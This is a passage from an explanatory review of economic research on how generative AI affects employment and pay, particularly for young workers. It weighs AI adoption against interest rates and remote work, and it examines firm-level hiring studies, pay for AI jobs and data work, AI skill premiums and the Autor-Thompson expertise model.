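Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that interest rates, not AI, explain the decline. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI products. They found that vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT appeared. About 38% of workers in that fifth are in information, finance, and professional and technical services, which are sensitive to borrowing costs, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth.

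Iscenko and Curto Millet also doubt that companies could have replaced people with AI so quickly. Nearly half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI launched its business version of ChatGPT. In late 2023, fewer than 6% of large businesses used AI to produce goods or services.

A general hiring freeze can look like a fall in demand for young workers. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers of every age from 22 to 65, and employers neither hire nor lay off anyone for a year. The group aged 22–25 loses its 25-year-olds and gains no new 22-year-olds, so it shrinks from 400 to 300. The group aged 30–33 stays at 400, because last year's 29-year-olds have joined it. Vacancies for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, which fits this account. But postings don't show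 who got the job, and an employer can advertise a junior role and give it to someone with five years' experience.

Frank and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from state records of unemployment insurance claims. They estimated the chance that a worker in each broad occupation group was claiming benefits. In the most exposed occupations, this risk began rising in early 2022 and leveled off after ChatGPT's release. Its rise relative to other occupations closely followed the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Once they accounted for the interest rate, whether a date fell before or after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more.

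Their result is compatible with the payroll study because the insurance data cover workers of all ages who have lost a job, while the ADP decline comes from young people not being hired. Frank and colleagues studied young people using the LinkedIn profiles of more than ten million graduates. The classes of 2021 and 2022 entered highly exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and the gap opened months before ChatGPT appeared. The 2021 and 2022 classes were also underrepresented in highly paid jobs, which suggests that the overall market for graduates weakened. A job posting analysis in Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, also finds that the relative decline in exposed occupations began before 2022, with no clear further break afterward.

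Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most exposed to AI are, if anything, less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, is highly sensitive to rates but barely exposed to AI. This is why adjusting for interest rates changed so little in their table. But their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries. They acknowledge that it may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

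They also point out that the gap kept widening after interest rates had peaked, but this counts against the interest rate explanation only if hiring should have recovered once rates fell. If employers cut hiring in spring 2022 and kept it low, the number of employees aged 22–25 would keep shrinking for four years, until everyone hired before the cut had turned 26.

Their reply to the hiring-freeze argument is stronger. More of the exposed occupations require a degree, so they depend more on people who start work at 22 or later, and a freeze would shrink their youngest group faster. But the gap is similar in occupations that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, where exposed and other occupations differ less in this respect.

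Tucker offers the best estimate of how much interest rates matter. Unexpected changes in monetary policy may explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment through mid-2025, although exposed industries were not especially sensitive to such changes.

In February 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that the decline in employment became significant only in 2024, after adjusting for changes in each firm's overall employment. They accept that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier fall. AI is a more plausible cause of a decline that began in 2024, because companies had had time to adopt it by then. But in the August 2026 version of the study, the firm-adjusted estimates were more sensitive to how the researchers prepared the data.

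Frank and colleagues list two other possible causes, which apply mainly to technology companies. These companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and for tax years 2022 to 2024 the law required firms to spread deductions for domestic software development over several years. These causes can't explain most of the gap in the payroll data, because it hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations and shrinks only slightly when they leave out technology firms.

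### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that researchers have mistaken the effect of remote work for that of AI. The two are easy to confuse because the jobs people can do from home are mostly the jobs language models can help with. The rankings of occupations by AI exposure and by remote work have a correlation of 0.77.

Remote work could reduce junior hiring because beginners need supervision and learn from the people around them, and both are harder at a distance. In one study that Lambert and Schindler cite, software engineers who sat near their teammates received 18% more feedback on their work, and younger engineers benefited most. If remote work makes beginners slower and more expensive to train, employers may prefer people who need less training.

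Lambert and Schindler tested whether AI exposure or remote work better explained the fall in the share of new hires who were junior, using 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Considered alone, each predicted a similar fall. A difference of two standard deviations in either one was associated with a fall of about five percentage points by 2025. When they considered both together, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Companies and regions that had actually advertised remote jobs in 2021–2022 also hired relatively fewer juniors afterward.

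Because the two rankings are so similar, a test like this depends on the few occupations where they differ. These include lawyers and family therapists, who can often work remotely but have relatively low AI exposure, and bank tellers and receptionists, who have to be on site but have fairly high exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that among occupations people can't do from home, young people's employment also grew more slowly in the more exposed ones. When they also adjusted for Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work, the gap shrank only from 17.9 to 15.2 points in one sample and from 19.3 to 18.5 in the other.

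They then copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and postings and defined juniors mainly by position, while the payroll study defined them by age. A 30-year-old who changes career can be a junior hire by the first definition but not the second. Nobody has yet shown which data set is more accurate.

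The two explanations may also be connected. The economist David Deming argues in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the pandemic split junior jobs into separate tasks and put routine office work into a form that machines can read. Firms that learned to assign tasks remotely in 2020 could more easily give those tasks to a chatbot in 2024. If so, part of the effect that Lambert and Schindler attribute to remote work may have come through AI.

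Lambert and Schindler's result concerns only the mix of junior and senior hires up to 2025, and they say that it doesn't rule out large effects of AI on the labor market. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was related to remote work, so the remote-work explanation deserves to be taken as seriously as the one based on interest rates.

### New jobs have no exposure score

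None of these studies can show whether AI created new jobs for young people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored the exposure of workers in ADP's records using the company's own system, which matches job titles to the government's 2010 list of occupations. An AI engineer is therefore probably counted as some kind of software developer, in one of the most exposed occupations.

The 11% fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations is a net figure. If a company employs three more young AI engineers and ten fewer young programmers, the records show a loss of seven young software workers. Employment in established kinds of work in these occupations may therefore have fallen by more than 11%.

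The exposure scores have the same limitation because they cover only tasks that O\*NET lists. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their usage measures only partly capture the new products and tasks that AI makes possible, and they call tracking new kinds of work an important direction for research.

This gap in the evidence matters most for young workers because Americans under 30 are the most likely to have new kinds of job title. Some of that work may be at start-ups too new for the main ADP sample. Including firms that entered or left the data produced similar results, but ADP's records still include few very small employers. Research that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggests that start-ups built around AI have fewer and more senior employees, so they may offer few jobs to beginners.

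## What happens to hiring at firms that use generative AI and agents?

Larger companies that adopt generative AI, or whose share prices rise as AI agents spread, seem to have slowed their junior hiring, while their senior hiring has changed little. Small firms that spend heavily on AI have grown faster than similar firms and have also added junior staff. Most managers say AI has not changed their headcount. These findings are hard to interpret because the companies that chose to use AI were already different from those that didn't.

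### Why researchers compare firms

Exposure scores are assigned by occupation, so clerks get the same score at a bank that has rebuilt its back office around AI as at one that has banned chatbots. Comparing the two banks directly also avoids some of the problems with comparing occupations, because if remote work reduces demand for clerks everywhere, it does so at both banks.

Firms don't adopt AI at random, so a change in hiring after adoption may have another cause. A start-up that has just raised money may buy AI subscriptions and hire ten people in the same month because it now has the money for both. A company in trouble may buy AI software as part of a plan to cut costs, and might have cut the same jobs without the software.

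In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) found that the typical AI adopter in their sample increased its headcount by 6.0% in the year before adoption, compared with 1.6% in 2024 for firms that never adopted AI. A third of the adopters had venture capital funding, versus a tenth of the others. The researchers work for Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, and Revelio Labs, which compiles workforce data from online profiles.

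Researchers therefore check whether the two groups were growing at similar rates before adoption. Some compare early adopters with firms that adopted later, since both chose to use AI. Others compare junior and senior staff within the same firm, so that anything affecting both equally cancels out.

### Junior hiring at firms that recruit AI integrators

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for at least one "integrator", someone to build generative AI into the firm's work. They searched 199 million job postings for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering", then used a language model to pick out the 131,845 that were for integrators. By March 2025, 10,433 of the 281,111 firms in the sample, less than 4%, had posted one. These firms had 16% of the sample's jobs.

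They then tracked each firm's staff using Revelio's data, which sorts jobs into seven levels of seniority, and counted the lowest two as junior. From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed similar paths at adopters and other firms. It began to fall behind at adopters in early 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so.

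The decline in junior employment came from reduced hiring. Adopters hired about four fewer juniors per quarter relative to other firms, and their juniors also left less often. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the drop in hiring as an 80% reduction, but they divide by 5.06 hires per quarter, roughly the average for all firms in the sample. Adopters are much larger and hire about 30 people per quarter, around half of them juniors, so the reduction in their junior hiring is closer to 25%.

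Much of the decline was in jobs exposed to AI. At firms that adopted AI, junior employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 7% relative to the least exposed, while senior employment in the most exposed occupations kept growing. In a smaller sample of 1,000 firms, the tasks AI does best became rarer in adopters' junior postings but not in their senior ones, though this result is only marginally significant.

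This can be consistent with experiments in which AI helps beginners most, because an experiment usually gives everyone a fixed set of tasks, whereas a firm can take tasks away. In one experiment that SIEPR describes, an AI assistant helped novice customer service agents resolve 30% more issues per hour and did nothing for the most skilled. At a firm, AI may do some junior tasks entirely, and if beginners get through the rest faster, the firm may need fewer of them. Juniors would gain if AI let them take over senior tasks, but Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign of this in the postings.

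The main weakness in the evidence is timing. Junior employment started to fall in the first quarter of 2023, before most of the 10,433 firms had advertised for an integrator. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for roles they expected AI to automate because that is cheaper than laying people off later, but their data can't test this.

They also lined firms up by the date of their first integrator posting. Relative to other firms, junior employment was flat for the eight quarters before that date, began to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8% lower after eight quarters. This is better evidence that adoption matters, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms cut hiring in anticipation, since firms that adopted in 2024 should then show a decline before they adopted.

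Interest rates are another possible cause. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment at adopters responded no more to unexpected rate changes between 2015 and 2021 than it did at other firms. This is some evidence against that explanation, but the rate increases of 2022 were far larger than any in that period.

### What share prices suggest about agents

Companies seldom publish how much they use AI agents, so Borri and colleagues inferred each company's exposure from the stock market. They studied 34.8 million job postings by 1,784 listed companies between January 2022 and July 2026.

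1. They measured how fast the use of agents grew each week. Their data came from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. AI use is counted in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Borri and colleagues counted tokens as agent use if the model's response ended by calling a software tool.
2. Over 26 weeks, they compared each company's share price with the growth of agent use, after allowing for movements in the stock market as a whole.
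3. They gave a high score to companies whose shares tended to beat the market in weeks when agent use grew quickly, and a low score to those whose shares tended to lag.

Investors seem to expect companies with high scores to benefit from agents, perhaps by selling more or spending less on staff, so a high score doesn't mean that agents threaten a company.

When a company's exposure was one standard deviation higher, its job postings grew 2.11% less over the next six months and 3.20% less over nine. To get closer to cause and effect, Borri and colleagues studied the release of Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable version of Anthropic's coding agent, on September 29, 2025. They held each company's exposure score at its level just before the release. Exposure had no significant relationship with postings in any month from January 2024 until the release. Afterwards, one standard deviation more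 exposure predicted 4.73% lower growth over six months, or about 90 fewer postings out of 2,000 for the average company.

Much of the gap comes from growth in job postings at the less exposed companies. Over the nine months after the release, the least exposed quarter of companies posted about 7% more jobs per month than in the summer of 2025, while the most exposed quarter posted about 1% fewer.

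The table shows the effect by type of job. Each figure is the change in job posting growth over six months for an additional standard deviation of exposure to agents, after accounting for exposure to AI in general.

| Type of posting | Postings of this type | The company's other postings |
|---|---|---|
| Senior job title | −0.4% | −4.5% |
| Requires six or more years' experience | +1.5% | −4.9% |
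| Expects the worker to use AI tools | −0.2% | −5.2% |

None of the figures in the middle column can be distinguished from zero. Postings that expect workers to use AI held up, but they made up 2.3% of all postings, far too few to offset the slowdown in the rest. The difference between them and other postings is only weakly significant.

A company whose employees quit less often can keep the same headcount with fewer advertisements. Share prices reflect what investors expect, which may differ from what a company does. Borri and colleagues checked this by searching regulatory filings. One standard deviation more exposure raised the chance that a company would mention AI agents in the next six months by 1.4 percentage points, from an average of 5.5%. The exposure score therefore contains some information about real use, but not much. On its own, it explains less than 1% of the differences in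 posting growth between companies.

The pattern across occupations and industries is harder to explain. After the release, one standard deviation more exposure predicted a slowdown of 2.8% in production and transportation jobs, even though AI agents can't do physical work such as driving a truck. That was about the same as the slowdown in sales and office jobs (2.7%) and in management and professional jobs (2.3%). Across industries, the slowdown was largest at health companies and close to zero in high technology, where one would expect coding agents to matter most.

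Borri and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect is widespread. It could also mean that high-scoring companies had something else in common that slowed their hiring from late 2025. The lack of a gap before the release makes a long-standing difference less likely, but doesn't rule out one that emerged that autumn. For example, companies might have been saving money to invest in AI, as SIEPR suggests for some recent layoffs. But exposure to agents did not predict higher capital spending once Borri and colleagues accounted for exposure to AI in general.

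### Firms that grew after buying AI

SIEPR reports that employment at firms that adopted AI grew by 10% in the following two years. The figure comes from Kharazian and colleagues, who used Ramp's payment records to measure AI spending at 21,559 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter from the first of three consecutive months in which it spent at least $100 on AI. They compared adopters with firms that reached a similar level of spending later.

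| | Never adopted | Lower-spending adopters | Highest-spending third of adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average headcount | 104 | 193 | 27 |
| Monthly AI spending per employee | – | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Effect on headcount | – | −0.6% (not significant) | +10.2% |
| Effect on entry-level headcount | – | −1.7% (not significant) | +12.0% |

The 10% therefore applies only to the third of adopters that spent the most per employee, which are mostly small firms. SIEPR mentions the role of high spenders once but omits it when repeating the figure. The 10% is also the average gap over two years between these firms and later adopters, so it doesn't show how much these firms grew in total.

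AI probably did not cause all of this. A firm with the average figures for the high-spending group would pay about $900 a month for AI and hire nearly three extra people, at an average salary of around $126,000. The estimated gap also keeps widening, to 32% after 18 months and 57% after two years, though the last figure is imprecise. It seems more likely that firms about to grow quickly buy a lot of AI than that $900 a month has such an effect.

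Kharazian and colleagues compared early with late adopters to reduce this problem, but did not eliminate it. In three of the 11 months they checked before adoption, headcount at high-spending firms already differed significantly from headcount in the comparison group. The gains were statistically significant only in the information sector, which includes software and media companies.

Headcount also leaves out freelancers. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses Ramp's data to study firms that relied on online freelance marketplaces before ChatGPT. These firms later spent more on AI and less on freelancers, adding about three cents of AI spending for every dollar they cut from freelance spending. A firm can therefore add employees while replacing freelancers with AI.

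### What managers report

Surveys cover a much wider range of firms, most of which report no change in employment. SIEPR says that 80% of executives in a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta had yet to see AI investments change their headcount or improve productivity. In the Census Bureau's winter 2025–26 survey, almost 96% of businesses reported no effect on employment.

Earlier Census surveys also found little effect on employment. The Census Bureau (2025) reported this for new technology, including AI, but its data are from 2022, before generative AI spread. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues found in *The Impact of AI on the Workforce* that 27% of firms using AI had replaced some of their workers' tasks with it, but only about 5% had seen employment change.

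Newer Census data suggest that AI's effect on employment may depend on how thoroughly a firm adopts it. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, firms that used AI in more parts of the business and invested more in it performed better commercially, but were also more likely to report that it had reduced employment. Once these factors were taken into account, using AI for individual workers' tasks had no significant link to job cuts. Most firms are still at an early stage, and the paper reports that 57% of adopters use AI in three or fewer business functions.

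Managers may also overlook the effect that Hosseini and Lichtinger found. A manager who doesn't replace a departing junior analyst may not think of this as AI reducing employment. According to SIEPR, human resources executives say AI's effects show up more in merged roles and hires that never happen than in layoffs.

The effect may also be small. Juniors make up about 41% of staff at the adopting firms in Hosseini and Lichtinger's sample, and those firms have 16% of the sample's jobs. A 9% shortfall in those junior jobs comes to about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample, so most managers could still report no change.

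Surveys from early 2026 may soon be out of date. The Atlanta Fed (2026) found that firms were increasing their AI spending by 50% this year, to about $2,000 per employee, or roughly $170 a month. That is five times what Ramp's highest-spending group paid when it first adopted AI.

### How adopters can grow while hiring fewer juniors

A firm's total headcount and its junior headcount can move in opposite directions. The AI-adopting firms in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study average 546 employees, about 224 of them junior. Suppose such a firm ends up with 20 fewer juniors (about 9%) and 40 more senior employees than it would have had without AI. Its headcount is then 20 higher, and a researcher who counted only total staff would conclude that AI had created jobs.

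But this can't fully reconcile the studies, because Kharazian and colleagues found that entry-level headcount rose more than other headcount at the highest-spending firms. Both studies count Revelio's lowest two seniority levels as junior, so the definition doesn't explain the difference.

The more likely reason is that the two studies covered different kinds of firm. The high-spending firms in Ramp's data have 27 employees on average. Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters are 20 times larger, and their sample excludes any firm that filled fewer than 20 positions between January 2021 and March 2025. Ramp's lower-spending adopters, which are also larger, are a little more like theirs. Total headcount did not change at these lower-spending firms, while the entry-level share of staff fell by half a percentage point.

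AI may therefore affect hiring differently at young and established firms. A software start-up that can build products faster needs people to sell and support them, including beginners. An established company may already have many juniors doing routine work, and it can reduce their number by not replacing those who leave. The slowdown in non-senior postings at listed companies fits this account, but none of the three studies tests it directly. Applying Ramp's spending measure to firms with several hundred employees would help show whether it is correct.

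Findings on job postings also differ. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that adopters posted fewer jobs than other firms from early 2023, while Federal Reserve research that SIEPR cites found no evidence that adopting AI reduced firms' postings.

### Do adopters take jobs from their rivals?

Even if AI caused the growth at Ramp's high-spending firms, some of that growth may have come from rivals, which would inflate the estimate. If an adopter with 50 employees hires five people from a rival of the same size, the adopter becomes 22% larger than the rival, but the total number of jobs doesn't change.

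Kharazian and colleagues' estimate may partly reflect adopters taking business from competitors. They compare adopters with later adopters and adjust for sector, so many of the comparison firms could be competitors. Babina and colleagues checked for this with earlier AI by looking at whole industries, but the Ramp study includes no such test. In any case, the number of jobs is small, since an extra 10% at 1,664 firms with 27 employees each is about 4,500 jobs.

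The losses may be overstated in the same way if graduates whom adopters turn away find jobs at firms without AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger warn that their results can't simply be scaled up to the whole economy.

The sample suggests that other firms did not take on all the juniors. Average junior employment across adopters and non-adopters combined stopped growing in mid-2022 and began to fall by mid-2023, while senior employment kept rising. But adopters have only 16% of the jobs, and higher interest rates and remote work may also have reduced junior hiring, so AI may not be the main cause of the fall.

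## What has AI done to pay?

Pay in the occupations most exposed to generative AI has changed little relative to pay in other occupations, even though employers have hired fewer young people into them. The new AI jobs pay from about $15 an hour to $300,000 a year. Employers who ask for AI skills advertise much higher salaries than those who don't, but a good part of that gap probably comes from differences in the kinds of job and company.

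### From data annotators to directors of AI

The most quoted pay figures for AI jobs come from LinkedIn, which analyzed the salaries in job listings. The table combines the figures in Axios with those in Burleigh (2026), *Women only accounted for 26% of hires in jobs with AI skills*.

| Type of job | Listed annual pay |
|---|---|
| Director of AI | About $300,000 |
| Head of AI | $236,000 |
| Member of technical staff | $223,000 (Axios) or about $245,000 (Burleigh) |
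| Average AI posting | About $177,000 |
| Average posting for other work | About $80,000 |
| Data annotator | $51,000 |

Axios gives the median, or middle, salary for technical staff. Burleigh gives what the role "typically" pays, which may be an average raised by a few very large offers. Both figures cover only advertisements that state a salary and probably leave out company shares, which can be worth a lot at an AI lab.

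The pay gap of nearly $100,000 between AI postings and other postings compares AI engineers and heads of AI with everybody else, including shop assistants and cooks. Most people who could get the AI engineer's job could also get a well-paid job in ordinary software development, so the gap doesn't show what a worker would gain by moving into AI.

### The people who train the models

Annotators' median listed pay of $51,000 is about $24.50 an hour for someone who works full time all year, but many don't. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the labor union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports on a survey of 160 American data workers from April to July 2025. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year.

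Two-thirds of these workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks to appear, and a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for any of that time. Someone who is paid $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight hours without pay earns about $11.75 an hour overall. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer.

The low median partly reflects who answered the survey. Nearly half were part-time employees, whose median pay was $14.60 an hour. Full-time employees had a median of $21 an hour, or about $43,700 a year, which is much closer to LinkedIn's figure. The survey also covered content moderators and people who rate search results, not only annotators. Respondents came through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to take part, and the union has an interest in showing that conditions are poor.

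About a fifth of respondents were independent contractors, who have no legal right to a minimum wage or overtime pay. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that workers on Outlier, an online platform for this kind of work, said they mostly get nothing for training and meetings. One American put the real rate at less than $5 an hour. That is one person's estimate, but it shows how far actual pay can fall below advertised pay when some of the work is unpaid.

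Some contractors earn far more. Mercor, a start-up that supplies trainers to AI companies, pays around 30,000 people by the hour, including lawyers, doctors and osteopaths, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). The $1,000 an hour in the title is the top of the range, so it is a poor guide to what a typical trainer earns. But the wide range makes sense, since catching a fluent model's mistakes in medicine or law takes a specialist, and few are available.

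### Data center pay

The Economist reports that installation and maintenance jobs at data centers advertise wages about 40% higher than comparable work elsewhere. The figure comes from Indeed Hiring Lab, which found a gap of 42%, or $10 an hour, in postings that state hourly pay, but only 12% in postings that state annual pay. Both gaps are between medians across all installation and maintenance work, so the comparison may be between technicians who install servers and people who repair washing machines.

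Indeed Hiring Lab still found large gaps in a follow-up that compared postings with the same job title. Between January and June 2026, the median advertised salary for facilities managers was about $50,000 (63%) higher at data centers than elsewhere. The gap was $30,000 for construction managers and $10 an hour for network technicians.

Some of the extra pay reflects who the employer is. The ten largest technology companies placed 71% of data center postings in the first half of 2026, and they might pay a facilities manager more than a school district does for any building. The work is also less pleasant, and some of the extra pay compensates for the hours. About a quarter of data center postings ask for travel up to half the time, compared with less than 1% of other postings, and data center postings for IT support staff are nearly 40 times as likely to mention night work. But data center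 jobs also come with better benefits, which the pay figures leave out.

Other sources also find that the building boom has raised pay, but their estimates differ widely. Construction workers on data center projects earn an average of $39.33 an hour, 32% more than those on other projects, according to data from the hiring platform Skillit reported by Fortune (2026). *Skilled Trade Workers Are Earning More in America's AI Data Center Hotspots*, by the payroll company Gusto, compares areas instead of projects. It finds that median wages in seven building trades were 7.1% higher in areas with many data centers, and 5.8% higher after adjusting for the cost of living, the mix of occupations and company size.

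Gusto's figure is smaller partly because it includes electricians who wire houses in those areas and never enter a data center. That also makes it a better guide to how the boom has affected skilled workers in general. Official data also show pay rising fast across the industry. The Economist reports that in the year to June 2026, average hourly earnings rose by nearly 8% at electrical contractors and by more than 13% in electrical-equipment manufacturing. Overtime may account for some of the increase.

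### Do AI skills raise pay?

Most workers will never be AI engineers, but an accountant or a nurse might earn more by learning to use AI. The usual way to estimate how much more is to compare the salaries in job postings that ask for AI skills with those in postings that don't. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) does this with Lightcast data. In 2025, 1.12 million American postings, 2.8% of the total, asked for AI skills, and most were for people who use AI and don't develop it. The accounting firm reports these premiums by sector:

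| Sector | Premium for AI skills, United States, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Consumer markets | 150% |
| Energy, utilities and resources | 87% |
| Manufacturing | 78% |
| Technology, media and telecoms | 65% |
| Professional services | 55% |
| Financial services | 54% |
| Health | 39% |
| Government and public sector | 24% |

In its American analysis, PwC doesn't explain how it calculated these premiums or what it adjusted for. It suggests that consumer businesses pay such high premiums because AI skills are scarce there. A simpler explanation is that most jobs in that sector are badly paid and the few that need AI skills are not.

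Suppose a retail chain advertises for 90 shop assistants at $40,000 and 20 data analysts at $100,000. Only ten of the postings, all for analysts, list AI skills. The average salary is $100,000 in those postings and $46,000 in the rest, a premium of 117%, even though an analyst would earn no more by learning to use AI.

Comparing analysts only with other analysts would solve that problem but wouldn't account for differences between employers. If a large bank pays all its analysts $120,000 and asks for AI skills, while a small insurer pays $90,000 and doesn't, the measured premium is 33%, even though the bank might have paid $120,000 anyway. Seniority can inflate the premium too, because a company may ask for AI skills mainly in jobs that also require ten years' experience. The best estimates therefore compare jobs with the same title and required experience at the same company.

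Even these estimates can be too low. If learning AI gets the insurer's analyst a job at the bank, the analyst earns $30,000 more, but a comparison within the bank would miss that gain. Comparisons within a company would also miss the gain if the company expects everybody to use AI and raises everybody's pay.

The premium is probably much smaller between similar jobs. In the Census data, most of the extra pay for new technology-linked job titles disappears in comparisons of similar people in the same occupation, industry and county. On Upwork, advertised hourly rates for AI-related projects are barely higher than for other projects in the same category. Neither comparison directly estimates what AI skills are worth to an American employee, but both suggest that taking an AI course is unlikely to lead to a 50% raise.

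### Pay in exposed occupations

ADP's payroll records show no fall in young people's pay to match the drop in their employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay grew at about the same rate in more and less exposed occupations, at every age. But base pay leaves out bonuses, commissions, overtime and shares, which make up a larger part of income in the well-paid office jobs that AI affects most, so this data would not show a cut in bonuses.

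Average pay can also hide a change when employers hire fewer juniors. If a firm with ten juniors and ten seniors lets the number of juniors shrink to six, its average pay rises even if nobody gets a raise, because seniors usually earn more.

| | Juniors | Seniors | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 at $60,000 | 10 at $120,000 | $90,000 |
| Fewer juniors, same salaries | 6 at $60,000 | 10 at $120,000 | $97,500 |
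| Fewer juniors, all salaries 8% lower | 6 at $55,200 | 10 at $110,400 | $89,700 |

Average pay rises by 8% in the second row although nobody got a raise, and it hardly changes in the third although everyone earns 8% less. Average pay can also be misleading within a single age group, because when hiring slows, the 22- to 25-year-olds who remain have been at the firm longer and so tend to earn more.

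Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this by looking separately at new hires and people who stayed at the same firm. Among those who stayed, pay after inflation grew more slowly in the more exposed jobs, for both older and younger workers. Starting pay had no obvious relationship with exposure for young hires, and it rose slightly faster in exposed jobs for older hires. All these differences are small compared with the gap of roughly 20 percentage points in young people's employment.

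Young software developers were a partial exception. Their pay grew somewhat faster than older developers' pay after ChatGPT appeared, though the difference later narrowed. The faster growth may only reflect companies no longer hiring lower-paid young developers.

Borri and colleagues found a similar result for advertised pay in their study of AI agents at listed companies. After Claude Code 2.0 was released in September 2025, companies more exposed to agents posted fewer jobs but did not advertise lower salaries. One standard deviation more exposure was associated with 0.6% higher growth in advertised salaries over six months, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

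That estimate has the same weakness as the simple average in the table. Borri and colleagues averaged the salaries stated in each company's postings, and the slowdown was concentrated in postings for non-senior jobs. A company that advertises fewer junior jobs will have a higher average even if it pays the same as before for each job. Their result rules out a large cut in advertised pay, but salaries for the same jobs may have fallen slightly.

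### Evidence that AI affects wages

Pay seems to have risen faster in industries that could make more use of AI. The economist Christos Makridis and his coauthor Andrew Johnston scored each industry in each state by how exposed its workers' occupations were to AI before the pandemic, then followed the industries from 2017 to 2024. By 2024, one standard deviation more exposure went with 4.8% higher wages, 3.9% more jobs and 10% higher productivity than in comparable industries in the same state. Makridis describes a standard deviation as roughly the difference in exposure between a paramedic and a public relations manager.

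Employment rose in work where AI mainly helps people, such as marketing or financial analysis. In work that AI can do more independently, such as basic data processing or routine customer service, employment did not change significantly but wages grew more slowly.

AI probably doesn't account for all of the overall gain, because productivity in the more exposed industries began to pull ahead in 2021, before ChatGPT. Makridis attributes this to early business tools such as GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, but few businesses used AI even two years later. The pandemic is a more likely cause of the early gains, since office work boomed while many other industries struggled. The wage figure may also include the effect of hiring fewer juniors.

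The finding that wages grew more slowly where AI works independently is easier to believe, because ADP's figures for people who stayed in their jobs point the same way. Employers seldom cut salaries, but they can give raises below inflation. This would reduce real pay so gradually that a few years of data might barely show it.

### Why automation can push pay either way

Autor and Thompson's expertise model, developed to explain why bookkeepers and inventory clerks fared differently, shows why automation doesn't necessarily lower pay. In the model, anyone who can do a hard task can also do easier ones, but not the reverse. A job is a bundle of tasks, and each worker must be able to do all the tasks that machines haven't taken over. When machines take over a task, employers no longer need the skill it required.

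Suppose a town has 1,000 workers. Its billing clerks enter invoices, which anyone can do, and settle disputed bills, which takes training that only 100 people have. The numbers are invented, but the directions of the effects follow from the model.

| | People able to do the job | Billing clerks | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 100 | $30 |
| Software enters the invoices | 80 | 80 | $36 |
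| Software settles the disputes | 1,000 | 160 | $21 |

If software enters the invoices, the clerks spend the whole day on disputes, including complicated ones that a few experienced colleagues used to handle. Twenty of the 100 clerks can't do this work. The other 80 settle more disputes than before and are harder to replace, so they earn more.

If software settles the disputes instead, anybody in town can do the remaining work. People in lower-paid jobs apply until billing pays no better than their other options. The occupation grows, but the original clerks' training no longer earns them higher pay.

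The occupation grows like this only if customers buy much more of the service when it gets cheaper, which Autor and Thompson assume. Software also makes each clerk more productive in both cases, which pushes pay up. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) therefore describe the effects more cautiously. When an occupation loses its expert tasks, employment rises and pay falls or stays flat, as happened to inventory clerks after 1980. When it loses its easy tasks, pay rises and employment falls or stays flat, as happened to bookkeepers over the same period.

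Autor and Thompson tested the model on 303 occupations, using the words in each task's description to measure how much expertise the task takes. They treated a word as a sign of expertise if it is rare in everyday English and belongs to a particular field, as "catheter" does to medicine. Pay grew faster and employment grew more slowly in occupations whose remaining and added tasks came to require more expertise than in other occupations. The reverse was true where the tasks came to require less.

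The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations that gained tasks grew in both pay and employment. In those that lost tasks, employment fell but pay did not. New tasks therefore seem to benefit the workers who get them, with larger pay gains if the tasks are hard.

### Which tasks is AI taking?

AI's effect on pay in an occupation should depend on whether it takes over the simpler tasks or those that require experience. If it does the document searches that law firms give to beginners, the remaining lawyers should earn more, and beginners should find it harder to enter the profession. If it gives new customer service agents answers that used to take years to learn, experience becomes worth less, and pay should gradually fall.

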